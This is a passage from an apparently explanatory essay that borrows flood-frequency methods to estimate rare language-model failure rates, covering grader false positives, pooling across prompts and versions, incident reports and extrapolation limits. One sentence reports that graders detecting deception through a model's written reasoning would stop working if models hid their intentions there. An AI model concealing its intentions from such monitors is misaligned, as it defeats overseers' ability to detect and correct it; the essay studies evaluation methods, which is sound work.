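Unless the target is an exact sentence, someone has to decide which answers count as failures. At this scale that is usually another language model. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how the image-sharing site Pinterest handles the same problem when it estimates the share of views that go to forbidden content. If the true rate is θ, the grader catches a fraction r of real violations and wrongly flags a fraction f of everything else, the measured rate is

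rθ + f(1 − θ)

When θ and f are both 0.1 percent, about half of the flagged items are false alarms. When failures are much rarer than f, nearly all flagged items are false alarms. The straight-line forecast is about 1.2 failures per million answers. A grader that wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless answers would flag about 1,000 per million, so the measured rate would be more than 800 times too high.

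*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026), an account of 21 automatic graders at the education company MagicSchool, also concludes that once real failures are rare, false positives outnumber them even at a rate as low as 1 percent, and the flags overwhelm the people who review them.

Solving the formula for θ gives a correction:

θ = (measured rate − f)/(r − f)

The correction needs good estimates of f and r, which come from answers that people have also graded. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds confidence intervals that allow for error in those estimates as well as in the test itself. The correction works well when failures are fairly common. But to detect a failure rate of 1.2 in a million when the false-positive rate is 0.1 percent, a developer would have to know f to within about one in a million, which takes roughly a billion human-checked answers. Having people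 check only the flagged answers is far less work, since a million answers would include about 1,000 false alarms and one real failure.

False alarms from the grader can make the forecast too low, even though they add failures to the test. A constant false-positive rate puts a floor under every measured elicitation probability, which makes the differences between prompts look small. In the example, a floor of 0.1 percent would raise the one-in-100 value from 10^−6 to 0.1001 percent and the one-in-1,000 value from 10^−4 to 0.11 percent, so the two would be almost equal. The Gumbel-tail line through these values gives a worst-query risk of 0.2 percent in a billion queries, compared with 45 percent without grader error.

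Missed failures are harder to correct because people rarely check the answers a grader passes. Williams and colleagues point out that graders often detect deception by reading the model's written reasoning, and that this would stop working if models learned to hide their intentions in that reasoning. A rating curve calibrated for one channel fails in a similar way once the river leaves that channel.

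### Pooling behaviors, prompts and model versions

Jones and colleagues fitted a separate line to ten scores for each of 19 dangerous substances. A hydrologist might want to pool the scores, as in the index-flood method. Each substance would keep its own level, while all 190 scores would help to estimate one shared exponent. If the samples were independent and the exponent was the same for every substance, its standard error would fall from 32 percent to about 7 percent. The worst-query forecast in the example would then range from 0.38 to 0.51.

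Pooling the substances is an inference from flood practice, and Jones and colleagues did not try it. It would need a homogeneity test first. Chance alone should make the 19 separately fitted exponents differ by about 32 percent, so a much larger spread would mean that the substances don't share a tail. Hydrologists learned from Dalrymple's test that passing can be weak evidence of homogeneity, and with ten scores per substance this test would miss moderate differences. The samples also aren't fully independent, just as records from river gauges in the path of the same storm aren't. A language model wrote the queries for every substance from the same instructions, so a kind of attack missing from one sample is probably missing from all of them.

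Researchers have published methods for pooling ordinary failure rates. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, divide a model's tasks into domains, such as law and coding, and subdomains, such as Python and C++. Results for Python help to estimate the failure rate for C++, but results for law do not. They describe an earlier method, HiBayES, that also partly pools results. The fewer test results a subdomain has, the more its estimate moves towards the average of its group. Hosking and Wallis's comparisons of pooled and single-site estimates support this compromise. But a shared failure rate gives little information about the shape of the tail, which matters more for rare failures.

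Flood hydrologists also estimate floods on rivers with no gauge, using features such as drainage area. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) similarly predicts failures from the wording of prompts. Qwen 2.5 7B answered a set of safety prompts five times each, and 4,923 prompts produced no failure. With more answers, 790 of those (16 percent) produced at least one. A statistical model used only the text of the prompts to pick out the riskiest tenth, and 41 percent of that tenth later produced a failure. For a second model, Gemma 3n E4B, only 3.8 percent of the prompts that had produced no failure at first did so later.

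The wording therefore provides information about risk that five clean answers do not. The researchers use their scores only to choose which prompts to test again, not to estimate each prompt's failure probability. That seems right, since a regression trained on known failures can't be expected to recognize a new kind of failure.

Pooling data across versions of a model would help with short records. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* is the closest example of this. It takes a model before and after fine-tuning (extra training for a particular purpose) and exaggerates the difference between them until a rare failure becomes common enough to count. It then draws a line through the logarithms of the failure rates and extends it back to the real models. In a coding example, 2,000 answers from each real model typically contained no failures, and measuring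 the two rates directly took a few hundred thousand answers. The line's estimates were within a factor of about 2.5 of both measured rates. According to the paper, part of that accuracy was luck. The paper covers a fixed prompt and a failure chosen beforehand, so it doesn't show that a developer could reuse the whole tail estimated for one release on the next.

### Separate tails by type of use

A developer who knows that a rare kind of query exists can make the problem much easier by sampling it separately. Suppose one kind makes up one in 100,000 queries. A billion queries contain about 10,000 of that kind, so a test of 1,000 has an extrapolation ratio of only 10. Ordinary random sampling would need about 100 million prompts to include as many. The developer can then fit a tail to each kind of query and combine the tails in proportion to each kind's share of traffic, just as a hydrologist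 combines separate fits for winter floods and summer storms.

The shares have to come from real traffic, not from a test set. Software engineers call them an operational profile, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues use one to weight each domain and subdomain. Their method assumes that every task starts in a new chat with no memory of earlier ones, so it doesn't cover long tasks by agents. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues take one random sample a day that overrepresents riskier content, then weight that content back down. They use the sample to estimate rates for different countries, parts of the site and ages of content. Both methods break a failure rate down by group, but neither fits a separate extreme value tail to each group. That idea is borrowed from hydrology and is still only a proposal.

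The groups probably differ, since *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* found that failures follow systematic patterns across benchmark questions. An error in a group's share also does much less harm than an error in its tail. If attacks are twice as common as the developer thought, they produce only twice as many failures.

The approach fails for kinds of query that nobody has recognized. On the Ahr, analysts could separate summer floods from winter ones because people had recorded the summer floods of 1804 and 1910. The equivalent records for a new model would be reports of how earlier models failed.

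### Incident reports as historical floods

In principle, incident reports could extend the record of AI failures as a town's chronicle extends a river's flood record, with periods without reports also counting as evidence. Suppose a model has answered a billion queries, and each failure of a certain severity has a 1 percent chance of reaching a public database. If the database contains none, the 3/m rule gives an upper bound on the rate of such failures of 3 in 10 million queries, which is thousands of times lower than the bound from 3,000 clean prompts.

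But this inference depends entirely on the 1 percent reporting rate. If only one failure in 100,000 becomes public, the same absence of reports gives an upper bound of 3 in 10,000. No one knows the true reporting rate for most AI failures. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) lists what has to happen before a failure enters a database. Someone must notice the harm, recognize AI as the cause, make a record that survives and report it. The report must then reach the database and be judged relevant. Dramatic harm to an English-speaking consumer is likely to pass all of these steps, but harm from a credit model that quietly penalizes certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language probably won't. The perception threshold therefore depends on who was harmed and where, as well as how bad the failure was.

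The number of queries is often missing too. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, note that reports can rise because of more failures per use, more use, or more media attention. Their best data are for self-driving cars in California, where companies that test on public roads must report collisions by law and the state also records the miles driven, so they can calculate collisions per mile. For fraud with deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video), they had to estimate usage from the popularity of eight software projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Even for self-driving cars, the press-based AI Incident Database contained only 75 incidents in more than ten years, with an average reporting delay of 170 days. Abraham and colleagues conclude that current reporting can't support exact estimates of risk, and propose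 that experts use it to judge broader stages, such as whether a type of harm is rare or expanding.

Insurers would still like a number for the risk of AI failures. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) divides an index of incidents by an index of AI use, and the ratio falls over time. The incident index combines actual harms, blocked attempts at misuse and lawsuits, while the usage index combines numbers of users, amounts of text and spending. The report warns that the decline doesn't reveal the absolute level of risk, so nobody could use this ratio to place a point on a frequency curve.

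Near misses would be more informative than published harms. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends logging failures that someone catches before they take effect, and notes that aviation has long had a confidential reporting system for these. It also suggests calculating how much unreported incidents could change a result and giving the whole range. The reporting rate needs the most care because an error in it would affect every incident count in the same way, like an error in the correction to the old floods at Carlisle.

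*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) calls for updating estimates as new incidents and test results arrive, because the data are sparse and the tails heavy. The likelihood function that hydrologists use for old floods would be one way to do this, though that too is an inference. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes the analysis of AI incidents as still at an early stage and mostly focused on causes and general patterns.

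### Intervals and limits

The interval for this forecast must account for the choice of distribution as well as sampling error, as Asquith and colleagues' results on the Raritan showed. For the developer with 1,000 prompts, varying the shape by one standard error gives a worst-query risk from 0.2 percent to almost 100 percent. This range is too wide to help choose a safeguard, but it correctly shows that the developer needs more prompts.

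Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues run a Bayesian analysis with a set of priors, which are distributions describing what the analyst believes before seeing the data, and report the range of results. This matters most when a test finds no failures. After 3,000 clean answers, a uniform prior gives an average failure rate of about 1 in 3,000, while a prior that strongly favors very low rates can give 1 in 300,000, and the test can't show which prior is better. The range across priors covers disagreement about the failure rate but not about the shape of the tail across queries. Singh and Singh's ranges for repeated attempts go further in one respect, because they include every distribution consistent with the data.

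Some AI researchers have also moved toward stating limits like the Bureau of Reclamation's. Before looking at GPT-5.4's results, Williams and colleagues stated how common a new misbehavior would have to be for their audit to find it. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) predicts, with a stated level of confidence, how many safe answers a prompt will get before an unsafe one, and suggests using that number as a usage limit. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) recommends that researchers call their results an "observed frequency" rather than a probability, so that readers don't apply them too widely.

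None of these is a general limit on extrapolation. A table for language models in the style of Reclamation's might start like this, with the last two rows based on the longest extrapolation that Jones and colleagues checked, a ratio of roughly 1,000:

| Evidence | Rarest failure or query it can support |
|---|---|
| One clean answer to each of 3,000 prompts | Failures in 1 in 1,000 answers |
| About a million replayed conversations | Failures in 1 in 200,000 answers |
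| Elicitation probabilities for 1,000 prompts | The worst query in 1 million |
| Elicitation probabilities for 1 million prompts | The worst query in 1 billion |

These limits are judgments, like Reclamation's. The last two are probably too high, since forecasts within that range were often wrong by a factor of ten or more. A cautious developer would lower the limit for any behavior nobody has tested the method on, and would start again after adding a tool that changes what users can ask the model to do.
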